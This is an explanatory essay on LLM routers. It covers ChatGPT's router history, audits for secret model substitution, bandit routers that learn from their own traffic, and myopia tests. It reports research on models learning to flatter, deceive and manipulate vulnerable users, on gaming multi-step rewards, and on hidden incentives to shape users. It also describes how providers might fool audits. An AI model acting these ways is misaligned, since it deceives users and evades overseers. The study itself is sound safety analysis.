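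Altman then published figures that are hard to explain if the launch simply moved people to cheaper models. As quoted by Willison (2025), the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Before the launch, people had to pick a reasoning model themselves.

The figures count users, so a person who got one reasoned answer in a day counts as much as a person who got fifty. Plus users could still choose the reasoning model by hand, so the router may not have caused all of their increase. OpenAI could also have saved enough on easy requests to pay for the additional reasoning. The figures rule out a router that kept nearly everyone on the fast model, but they don't show whether OpenAI's total costs rose or fell.

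#### The withdrawal

When OpenAI ended automatic switching for Free and Go users in December, it said this was "to maximize choice". They would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes a Wired report in which an unnamed source said that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told Wired that, according to user feedback, people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience, and that automatic switching might return once the technology improved.

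The Decoder also points out that reasoning was expensive for OpenAI, so cost may well have been a motive for withdrawing the router. But in that case OpenAI saved money by removing the router, because more free users got the expensive model while it was running.

The withdrawal may have suited many of those users. In Mahmood's example, raising the penalty for waiting on the reasoning model from 0.15 to 0.20 lowers the user's utility from 0.83 to 0.78, below the 0.80 that the standard model offers, so the user and the operator both prefer the standard model. Someone with an everyday question who dislikes waiting may be in this position, but someone with a hard question who doesn't think to ask for reasoning is worse off. A count of daily active users can't distinguish these users, because it measures whether people come back, not whether their answers were right. In The Decoder's view, people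 wrongly expect faster answers to be better, and OpenAI should have educated them.

If Wired's source was right, the router departed from what OpenAI wanted. The company had trained it on signals such as correctness and preferred responses, and the resulting delays reduced a number the company cared about. Some users probably benefited because they got better answers than a router trained to maximize daily visits would have given them. This reading depends on one unnamed source, though OpenAI's own explanation is compatible with it.

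OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025 the company said that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations just as well, and began sending them to that model instead. The Decoder counted the December change as the removal of a safety feature, while OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. An assessor who looked only at cost and answer quality would have missed this safety role. OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety when it ended other automatic switching for Plus and Pro users in September 2026.

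#### Less reasoning without a router

OpenAI also changed how long its models think, which affects answers without involving the router. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the Standard and Light thinking settings, saying that users preferred faster responses. The same update shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more reasoning. OpenAI said this was an accident and restored the setting on 4 February. To people using Extended, the change could easily have looked like cost-cutting or a bad router.

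As of late 2026, most ChatGPT users decide for themselves how much thinking to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes thinking levels that paying users select and a Think button for Free and Go users. Business customers still have a setting that adds thinking automatically. When users reach a limit on thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that moving up from quick answers should feel like the same model taking more time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* up to 30 November 2026 don't mention automatic switching returning to the plans that lost it.

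### What outsiders can detect

If a router reports which model it picked, outsiders can estimate the users' total loss by running the other models on the same requests, grading the answers and looking up the prices, as Wang and colleagues did. It is harder to tell how much of that loss comes from a misaligned router and how much from the operator's cost-cutting, because outsiders rarely know the operator's computing costs, how much it would lose if a user left, or the value of λ. In Mahmood's example, they would need to know whether the reasoning model costs the operator 0.30 or 0.15, which list prices may not reveal.

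A more basic problem is that a company can charge for one model and secretly answer some requests with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and says it is hard to catch because customers see only text, and a dishonest company can use the genuine model for benchmark questions it recognizes or mix the two models' answers at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a company could also recognize specially written test queries, and it limits its method to models with public weights.

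#### A test that uses only text

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, also relies on public weights, but it can detect a company that substitutes only a small share of answers. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, then runs a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each returned answer is to that model. For each answer, the score is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

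An answer that the advertised model wrote should score near zero. But honest companies use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and these shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores center on zero, then counts how many answers still score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one honest answer in 200 would score that high. The auditor flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold set by running the advertised model under many legitimate configurations.

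An audit took 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. In the same team's comparison on short answers, an adapted version of the rank-based test detected no substitutions.

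Close relatives of the advertised model were the hardest substitutes to detect. With ordinary user settings, the test detected an older release of the same size 69% of the time when one provider served it. When the model's own developer served it, the test never detected it at a 10% substitution rate and detected it 7% of the time at 25%.

*KBF* (2026) tests for model substitution without the model's weights. It uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint to compare a reseller's service with the official one. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. Because it needs a trusted original for comparison, it can catch a dishonest reseller but not a developer that changes its own official service.

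#### From detection to cause

A positive result shows that another model probably wrote some of the answers, but not how or why the company chose which requests to divert. A learned router that diverts the easiest tenth of requests and a program that diverts a tenth at random could both produce a positive result. If the company sold access to one named model, diverting requests either way breaks its promise, however good the answers were.

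A negative result doesn't rule out cost-cutting by the operator, either. These tests identify which model wrote the text, so they would probably miss a cut in thinking time or a deliberate delay. An outsider can time the responses but can't easily tell deliberate slowing from a busy service. The tests also don't apply to a service like ChatGPT's Auto mode, which never promised a particular model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but outsiders can't verify that.

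### A conflict of interest by another name

A sceptic could say that "router misalignment" is just a new label for a conflict of interest between a company and its customers. Mahmood's main example supports this, since the router does exactly what the operator wants and the user still loses. The protections Mahmood suggests all change the relationship between operator and user, and none involves retraining the router. The label can also do harm by leading people to blame a component for a company's decision. In ChatGPT's case, OpenAI decided on the usage limits, the thinking times and the withdrawal of the router, although the change to Extended was accidental.

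The sceptic's account doesn't cover cases where the router departs from what the operator wants. In the version of Mahmood's example where the reasoning model costs 0.15, the operator and the user want the same thing and both lose. Changing prices or contracts wouldn't help, because the fault is in the router's target, which counts the cost of single attempts. The account also doesn't cover the router that sent nearly all harmful prompts to a model that complied with them, since even an operator who cared only about profit would probably have wanted to know about that.

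One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the operator would change the router after seeing evidence of a harmful pattern. If the operator would, the router is misaligned; otherwise, the operator has a conflict of interest with its users. The first case becomes the second if the operator discovers the pattern, finds that it saves money and keeps it.

This also gives operators a reason not to check their routers' choices. A company that never runs the other models on a sample of its traffic can truthfully say it didn't know its router was failing people, while it keeps the savings. An assessor should therefore ask whether the operator has ever made that comparison and what it did with the result.

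## Checking whether the router learns from its own deployment

An operator who never runs live traffic through the models the router didn't pick can't know what they would have done. A router that learns in use has the same problem, because it gets results only from the models it picked. Its choices therefore shape the data it later learns from, which creates a closed loop. A mistake in this loop can shrink, persist or grow, whereas a frozen router's mistake stays the same until someone retrains it.

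In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) say that retraining closes a loop only if the system's decisions affect what data enters the training set. Retraining on a table of every model's results for a fixed set of requests therefore leaves the loop open, however often it happens. If an operator instead retrains the router each month on logs of its own traffic, the loop is closed and completes one cycle a month, even though the router is frozen between retrainings.

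### How OrcaRouter learns

OrcaRouter, the ten-model router from Bao and colleagues, closes the loop after every request in its continued-update mode. Of the 424 numbers in the list x that represents a request, 40 are handcrafted measures such as length and formatting cues, and the other 384 come from a small, fixed embedding model. For each model i in the pool, the router keeps a matrix M(i), which records the kinds of request that model has handled, and a list v(i), which records the rewards it earned on them. It then computes

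score(i) = x·θ(i) + β √(xᵀ M(i)⁻¹ x), where θ(i) = M(i)⁻¹ v(i)

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is the exploration bonus for models with little data on similar requests, and β (1.0 by default) sets its weight. The router picks the model with the highest score, observes a reward r, and updates that model's record only:

M(i) ← M(i) + x xᵀ and v(i) ← v(i) + r x

This method, called LinUCB, is easier to follow with a single feature that always equals 1. M(i) is then the number of requests the model has handled (plus a small starting constant), v(i) is its total reward, and θ(i) is its average reward. With β at 1.0, the bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of requests, so a model with 25 requests gets a bonus of 0.20 and a model with 2,500 gets 0.02.

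The reward is

r = quality − 0.4 × cost − 0.3 × delay − penalties

with quality, cost and delay each on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalties are 0.5 for hitting a provider's rate limit and 0.3 for malformed output. An answer of quality 0.90 that uses a quarter of the cost scale and half of the delay scale earns 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.65. A worse answer, of quality 0.70, earns the same if it uses only 5% of the cost scale and 10% of the delay scale. Both scales stop at a maximum, so an answer that costs ten times the maximum loses no more reward than one that just reaches it.

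In frozen mode, the router switches off the bonus and stops updating. The version that came second on RouterArena ran frozen, so its result doesn't measure how well OrcaRouter learns in use. Bao and colleagues also trained four versions that started with empty records and received only the chosen model's reward. These scored between 69.8 and 70.7, about the same as always using DeepSeek-chat (70.3). One of the four ended up using about two of the ten models and sent 73% of requests to one of them.

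*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results under the same restriction. Its router averaged 73.6% on familiar tasks, compared with 70.9% for the largest model alone. But the router went through the recorded prompts 100 times, sampling a model anew each time. It could therefore learn from several models' results on the same prompt, whereas a live router usually gets only one.

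Partial feedback also slows learning. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on how much reward a router loses while it learns. With K models to choose from, the bound is √K times as large when the router sees only the chosen model's reward as when it sees every model's. With ten models, a router that sees only the chosen model's reward therefore needs ten times as many rated requests to get the same guarantee.

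### Where the reward comes from

In production, OrcaRouter's quality score can come from an automatic validator, a judge model, or user feedback. The learning rule treats all three the same, but they go wrong in different ways.

A validator, such as a suite of software tests, is hard to sway with flattering or persuasive wording, but its score reflects only what it checks. The router will learn to prefer a model whose code passes the tests, even if that code is difficult to maintain.

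Model judges have biases. *JudgeBiasBench*, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), covers 12 kinds, and even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. A judge's standards can also shift with the examples in its prompt. Ahmad (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, changed only these examples while keeping a set of answers about videos fixed. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 30 points on one dataset and 20 on another. Examples that leaned towards rejection did not cause a comparable drop.

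A shift like this may do little harm when the judge scores every model at the same time, since all the scores can rise together. A bandit router, however, compares scores from different dates. If the judge becomes more lenient in June, the models used heavily that month receive inflated rewards, while a model the router last tried in May keeps its stricter scores. The router then becomes even less likely to select that model again.

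Users' reactions are the most direct signal of what they like, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models in production, found them unsuitable for direct optimization. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well by recognizing the activity instead of judging the answer. A router with crude features could make the same mistake and credit a model for receiving the kinds of request whose answers people tend to rate highly.

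OpenAI, which also trained ChatGPT's router on live signals, had trouble when it used user feedback to train a model. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, according to *Expanding on sycophancy*. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

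*Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (2026) describes a router that learns from users' retries instead of asking for ratings, because asking disrupts the user's experience. Retries also miss some bad answers, since a user who gives up after one doesn't retry and looks the same in the data as a satisfied user.

### How an error locks in

Even an accurate reward signal can't correct a record that the router never updates. Suppose that model A succeeds on 70% of requests and the router has a long, accurate record of this. Model B used to be worse, and the router's record for it is 12 successes in 20 requests, or 60%. Its developer has since improved it, and it would now succeed on 75% of requests.

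A greedy router, which always picks the model with the best record, never tries B again, so it loses 50 successes per 1,000 requests indefinitely. A dashboard would not reveal this loss, because the router predicts a success rate of 0.70 for its choices and gets 0.70.

Now let the router choose at random between the two models on 5% of requests. Half of those go to B, so B gets one request in 40. After n new trials, B's expected record is

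(12 + 0.75n) / (20 + n)

which reaches 0.70 at n = 40. At one trial every 40 requests, that takes about 1,600 requests. Luck makes a large difference at this scale, since B's record after 40 trials would typically fall anywhere between 0.65 and 0.75. Once the router has switched to B, its random choices send one request in 40 to A, which costs about 1.25 successes per 1,000 requests. That is a small price compared with the 50 that the greedy router loses.

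LinUCB would retry B much sooner. With one feature and β at 1.0, B's 20 requests give it a bonus of 0.22 and a score of 0.82, well above A's. But the bonus depends on how much data the router has about B, not how old the data are. If B's stale record covered more than about 100 requests, the bonus would be too small to close the gap of 0.10, and the router could stay with A permanently. With 424 features the bonus shrinks far more slowly, so it would take a much longer record, but a long enough one can still prevent the router from correcting its error.

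Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy learners get stuck, assuming the options don't change. The cause is what they call a decoy, a false account of the rewards that fits everything the learner sees while it sticks to the wrong option. In this example, "A earns 0.70 and B earns 0.60" is a decoy because it is false only about the model the router no longer uses. They prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each option has some chance, possibly tiny, of sticking to the wrong option forever.

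Routers have one advantage here because requests differ. Slivkins and colleagues show that a greedy learner succeeds when rewards depend linearly on the features and the requests are diverse enough. Roughly, different models look best on different requests, so the router keeps collecting data on all of them. This helps a router for a general chat service more than one for a narrow customer-support tool, and only if the linear assumption holds.

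Exploration gives some users the less promising model, while most of the benefit goes to later users. A shadow audit, which Lee and Wong (2026) propose in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, avoids this by running every approved model on a small share of requests and recording all the results. Users can still get the answer the router would have chosen, while the operator pays for the extra ones. If the operator audited 5% of requests in the example, B would get its 40 trials in about 800 requests instead of 1,600. Audits also show whether the router has started choosing badly or a model has changed, which the operator can't tell from the router's own logs.

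Their router is designed to score models lower when it has little data on them, whereas LinUCB gives such models a bonus, and it relies on audits for new evidence. In a simulation with 4,800 requests and two rounds of model updates, it achieved roughly 97 to 98% of the value of a policy given the models' true current quality. This required auditing 28% of requests, and every one of the first 400, which many operators would find expensive.

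### Forgetting old data and keeping to a budget

The other remedy for stale records is to give them less weight as they age. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router based on LinUCB that multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.997 with each new request. An observation has about 37% of its original weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. The router also raises the exploration bonus of a model it hasn't used for a while, up to about 14 times the ordinary bonus.

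Forgetting alone doesn't change B's record of 0.60, but it gives new results more weight. If the router with 5% random exploration also forgot at this rate, B's expected record would pass A's after about 600 requests instead of 1,600. Forgetting also makes the records noisier. A model that gets one request in 40 would have a record equivalent to only about 17 trials, so the record would typically be off by 0.1, twice the real difference between A and B.

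Taberner-Miller tested recovery by lowering Mistral Large's recorded reward from about 0.92 to 0.75 for 608 requests while keeping its price the same. The router cut the model's share of traffic from 71% to 50%. After the reward returned to normal, the share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests. The router detects a decline in a model it uses faster than an improvement in one it has moved traffic away from, because only the decline shows up in data it is already collecting. By the end, average reward had recovered to 97.5% of its original level. Recovery took longer after deeper drops, and 608 requests were enough for full recovery, as Taberner-Miller defined it, only after drops of up to about 17%.

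ParetoBandit's treatment of cost is more unusual. In most routers the operator sets the cost weight λ, but here the operator sets a ceiling on average spending per request and the router adjusts λ itself. λ has a fixed part, 0.3 by default, and a moving part that changes after every request:

moving part ← moving part + 0.05 × (recent average cost / ceiling − 1)

The moving part stays between 0 and 5. If the router is overspending by 20%, λ rises by 0.01 per request, which makes the router less likely to choose expensive models. While the moving part is above zero, the router also excludes the most expensive models.

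In another test, Taberner-Miller made the most expensive of the three models almost free for 608 requests and then restored its price. Average spending then settled between 0.95 and 1.04 times the ceiling at all three budgets tested. A version with forgetting but no budget control spent 5.5 times the tightest ceiling. Forgetting had made the router less certain about the expensive model, which increased the model's uncertainty bonus, so the router kept sending requests to it.

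These tests replayed recorded scores and gave the router one for every request. Taberner-Miller acknowledges that sparse, noisy feedback from people remains untested. Two other judges ranked the three models in the same order as the original judge on average, and choosing by the original judge's scores still earned at least 97% of the best reward available under either of the other two. On individual prompts, though, each of them agreed with the original judge on the best model only about half the time.

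### What repeated retraining settles on

Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about. Write loss(θ′, data(θ)) for how badly a router θ′ does on the data that arise while router θ is in use. Two kinds of router then deserve separate names:

- A stable router θ is the one that minimizes loss(θ′, data(θ)) over all θ′. Retraining on its own data leaves it unchanged.
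- An optimal router is the one that minimizes loss(θ′, data(θ′)). No other router would do better once it was in use.

In the example with models A and B, "always use A" is stable under greedy retraining because the new data match A's record and include no results from B. "Always use B" is also stable, and it is the better router. So an operator who sees that retraining no longer changes the router can conclude that it is stable, but not that it is the better of the two.

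It is much harder to show that a router is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) that data from the current system generally don't show how a different system would perform once deployed. Retraining can even make a router worse, because the optimal system need not be stable, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. An operator who started with the best possible router could replace it with a worse one at the next update.

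How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback, which is the fraction of a small change in today's router that carries over into the next one through the data. If that fraction stays below 1 everywhere, repeated retraining settles on a single stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this point is also close to optimal when the data respond only weakly to the system. But convergence alone is only weak evidence that the router is good, because *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible system when the fraction is between one half and 1.

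### An experiment with a self-training router

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this feedback is for a language-model router in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. Their router chose between a fast and a slow mode of one small frozen model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 19,254 questions came from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In slow mode, the model reasoned before answering a maths problem and took a vote among five answers to a commonsense question. Gao and colleagues generated ten answers to each question in each mode beforehand and drew from these answers in every round.

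The router started by choosing each mode half the time. In each round, it handled 10,000 questions in the following way:

1. For each question, the router chose a mode five times, independently, and drew a stored answer each time.
2. Each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if not, minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens.
3. The mode that produced the best of the five answers became the training label. Questions counted for more when the best slow and best fast answers were further apart in score, and for nothing when only one mode had appeared.
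4. The router learned to predict these labels from five features of the question, and the new version handled the next round.

The loop arises at the third step. If the router chooses the slow mode for four of the five answers, that mode has four chances to produce the winner, so choosing a mode more often helps produce the evidence in its favor.

| | All questions | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
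| Slow-mode share at the stable point | 53.0% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| Average score at the start | 0.483 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Average score at the stable point | 0.500 | 0.452 | 0.539 |
| Average score if always slow | 0.634 | 0.713 | 0.571 |

The router moved by only 3 percentage points on average, and its score rose from 0.483 to 0.500. The last row shows how far this is from the best available score; its overall figure is derived from Gao and colleagues' averages for the two sets. The experiment kept at least a 10% chance of each mode, so the router could use the slow mode at most 90% of the time. That would have scored about 0.60, so the stable point captured roughly a seventh of the possible gain.

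Most of this shortfall probably comes from the training objective's penalty on large weights, not from the loop. The penalty pulled the router back towards an even split, which is likely why it sent only 56% of maths questions to a mode that scored 0.71 against 0.11. A weaker penalty might have produced a much better stable point with the same loop.

The feedback itself was weak. Near the stable point, Gao and colleagues estimated its strength at 0.066, so that at most about 6.6% of a small change in the router carried over into the next version. A linear approximation shows what this means for a persistent disturbance, such as a judge that slightly favours one mode. If the disturbance shifts the router by δ at every retraining and a fraction g of each shift carries over, the total shift is

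δ × (1 + g + g² + …) = δ / (1 − g)

At g = 0.066 this is 1.07δ, so the loop makes the disturbance about 7% larger than without feedback. The same team also simulated a lending market in which higher interest rates drove away safer borrowers. In the version with strong feedback, g was 0.57, which would multiply a persistent disturbance by 2.3. A one-off disturbance fades in both cases, but after three rounds 19% of it would remain in the lending model and practically none in the router.

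Strong feedback also makes the first retraining a poor predictor of where repeated retraining will settle. In the routing experiment, a 95% confidence region around the first retrained router contained the stable point in 85% of runs. In the lending simulation with strong feedback, the corresponding region contained the stable point in only 4% of runs.

### Control system or biased sampler

Whether a closed loop deserves alignment scrutiny depends partly on whether it steers towards something. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. ParetoBandit's budget control also has an explicit target, the operator's spending ceiling, but it only lowers spending when it is above the ceiling and doesn't raise it when it is below. When the expensive model became almost free, spending under the loosest budget fell to 23% of the ceiling.

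The greedy router that never retries model B is only a biased sampler. It collects data unevenly and doesn't correct for that, but nothing in it works to keep B out. If someone corrected B's record by hand, the router would switch to B and stay there. An analyst can remove much of a sampler's bias by giving more weight to results from rarely chosen models, provided the router logged the probability of each choice. If a model's probability was zero, there are no results to reweight, and the operator needs exploration or audits.

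Gao and colleagues' router is closer to a biased sampler than the word "self-improving" in their heading suggests. It returns to its stable point after a disturbance mainly because each round fits it afresh to data that barely depend on the previous version, and the feedback loop slightly slows that return.

A bandit router that keeps exploring and forgets old data is more like a control system, because it recovers from corrupted records by itself. This is an advantage when the reward is sound, but it makes the effects of a bad reward harder to correct. Suppose the reward comes from users' ratings, and the operator notices that a flattering model is getting too much traffic. Lowering that model's recorded score will work only until new ratings raise it again, so the operator has to change the reward or remove the model from the pool.

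An assessor can test whether a router learns from its own deployment by falsifying a model's record in a copy of the router and checking whether that model's traffic recovers. The assessor can also add a small, known bonus to one model's rewards and measure how much traffic moves. If the router corrects the false record and shifts traffic towards the bonus, it is steering towards its reward signal. If it does neither, it is mostly relying on old data. The size of the shift also matters, because a tiny bias in a judge can move a large share of traffic when two models are nearly tied.

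Thermostats also steer, but nobody audits them for alignment. A budget controller doesn't need such an audit either, because its sensor measures exactly what the operator cares about. A quality score is a much less reliable sensor, and a controller does harm when it successfully optimizes a faulty measurement.

### When users change too

The largest omission in Gao and colleagues' experiment is the lack of human users. The questions came from a fixed pool and the grader had the correct answers, so nobody could leave, learn to phrase requests differently or come to expect less. The feedback strength of 0.066 therefore applies only to the loop that runs through the training labels. Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops into five kinds, according to which part of a system its decisions affect, and a live router could have all five.

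| What the router's choices affect | How it could happen | In the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Only the chosen model's result enters the log | Yes, through the sampled answers |
| Who uses the service | People with badly served requests leave | No |
| The users themselves | People come to prefer the style of answer they usually get | No |
| What the router observes | People add phrases that trigger a stronger model | No |
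| The outcome before anyone records it | A slow model keeps a user waiting, and the user rates a good answer badly | Partly, since the mix of answers affects which mode wins |

Loss of users is especially hard to detect. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. Those speakers stop using the product, so the next version trains on even less of their speech.

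For a router, the same process can look like improvement. Suppose 30% of requests are hard, and a router that sends everything to a small model succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. Its overall success rate is 81.5%. If half of the hard requests disappear each month because people take them elsewhere, the success rate rises to 87% after one month and 91% after two, even though the answers are no better. A router that retrains on this traffic would get less and less evidence that it should use a large model.

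Shadow audits wouldn't catch this, because they test only the requests that still arrive. The operator would need to track the mix of requests over time, ask people why they left, or give a random group of users a different router for several months and compare who stays. The comparison would also detect changes in users' habits, whether accidental or rewarded by training.

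## Testing whether the router is myopic

A service's measured success rate rises when people stop bringing it hard requests, so a router could score better in the long run by giving poor answers that lead people to ask for less. Sceptics reply that a router is myopic, so it gains nothing from what users do later. Where this is true, it rules out failures that depend on changing users' later behaviour. People often defend the claim by pointing out that routers are small, but a router's size has little to do with whether it is myopic.

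### Credit, not size

Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to maximize a sum of present and future rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward is left, and training is myopic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove that myopic training gives a system no incentive to control later states or rewards, while ordinary training gives it an incentive to control all of them. The number of parameters plays no part in the proof. A very large language model trained at γ = 0 is myopic in this sense. OrcaRouter is tiny, but it would not be myopic if each choice earned the user's total satisfaction over the following month.

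In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program, earning a reward if the tests were correct, and then wrote the program, earning a reward if it passed them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but so easy that almost any program would pass. When the team credited each step only with its own reward, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on high-quality tests the model hadn't seen.

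Myopic training doesn't prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user who then clicks thumbs-up. Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step cheating could return when the reward for a step depended on what happened afterwards. Cursor's training signal has some of this dependence because it uses the user's next action, which comes just after the answer.

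### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The classic study of how myopia can fail is by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The title refers to changes in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to run together when they say a system "has an incentive":

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance.
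- It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

Almost any service that scores itself by its success rate has an incentive to discourage hard requests. Myopic training hides this incentive from the router but doesn't remove it, so a change in the training process could reveal it. Even then, the router might not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it can't predict which answers discourage people. An assessor who sees no bad behaviour therefore can't conclude that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues addressed this problem by building tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

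### Two tests of myopia

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss in that round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds only about 0.25 to the expected loss now, and the learner can then predict the other number without error. A myopic learner should still predict zero for both.

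The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should defect, so an agent passes this test only if it defects.

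Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a slower process that selects among learners or their settings by longer-run results. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained myopically, and the performance metric stayed the same.

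| Training method | Result | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary myopic training | Passed both tests almost every time | Not needed |
| Myopic training inside population-based training | Often failed both tests when populations were large and intervals short | Close to ordinary training, but up to 20% cooperation with ten learners and an interval of one round |
| Myopic training inside an outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval | Cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one round | Largely corrected |
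| Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs | Never mostly cooperated |

Context swapping, the remedy in the last column, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner takes its place, which weakens the outer loop's selection for cooperation.

The failures occur partly because the outer loop has a longer time horizon than the learners inside it. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every round. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents, one of which starts to defect. It scores 0.5, the best in the group, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. In the next round the copy scores 0.5, but the original defector scores −0.5 because its last move was a defection. One round later both defectors score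 −0.5, below the cooperators' 0, so the outer loop starts copying cooperators over defectors.

Q-learning failed for a related reason. It estimates the value of each move from the average reward that followed. Cooperating usually earns 0 for an agent that has been cooperating, and defecting usually earns −0.5 for one that has been defecting, because the reward also depends on the previous move. These averages can make cooperation look as good as defection, although defecting is always better in the current round. The agent failed only from a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise always learned to defect. Online bandit routers could still fail the same way, because they also learn from averages over their own past choices.

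### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment was closer to a real product. A small neural network was trained to predict what ten types of simulated users would click, and it recommended articles to them. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable.

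Over 20 trials, adding population-based training raised accuracy faster, changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change when the recommender was right more than 60% of the time, and less change below that level. This suggests that a weak predictor isn't good enough to exploit its influence on users, which would apply to many current routers.

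Context swapping did not help here. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to the task, because the copies of the audience become different over time and a recommender that does well with one may do badly with another. They call the simulation an extremely crude picture of reality. They also designed it so that users change, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can increase such changes but not how large they are in real services.

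### Later work on recommenders and user feedback

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared myopic recommenders with ones trained for long-run engagement. Their baseline was how simulated users' preferences would drift under random recommendations. Long-run training pushed all users' preferences towards the same point, and myopic training did so to a lesser degree. On the team's measure of unwanted influence, the long-run recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than one penalized for shifting preferences.

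A myopic system can still change its users as a side effect. A myopic router might get people used to short answers because short answers score well today. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on past interactions to forecast how a new recommender would change people, and in simulation, using this model worked almost as well as knowing the true dynamics. An operator with good logs could try something similar before releasing a router.

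In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A router that outputs only a model's name can't write a manipulative reply, but it could learn to send easily flattered users to the most flattering model in the pool. If those users give the reply a thumbs-up immediately, the router needs no foresight to learn this, so myopia wouldn't prevent it.

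### Outer loops around a router

An operator can train every choice myopically and still run a long-horizon process around the router.

| Outer loop | What it can change | Slow effect it could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among router versions by retention | All the router's weights | Keeping users whose requests are easy to satisfy |
| Tuning λ on monthly revenue | One number | Losing users whose requests cost more than they pay |
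| Rewarding whole conversations | The weights, through training | Steering people towards easier follow-up requests |
| Keeping or withdrawing the router according to daily use | Whether there is a router | Quick answers that bring people back |

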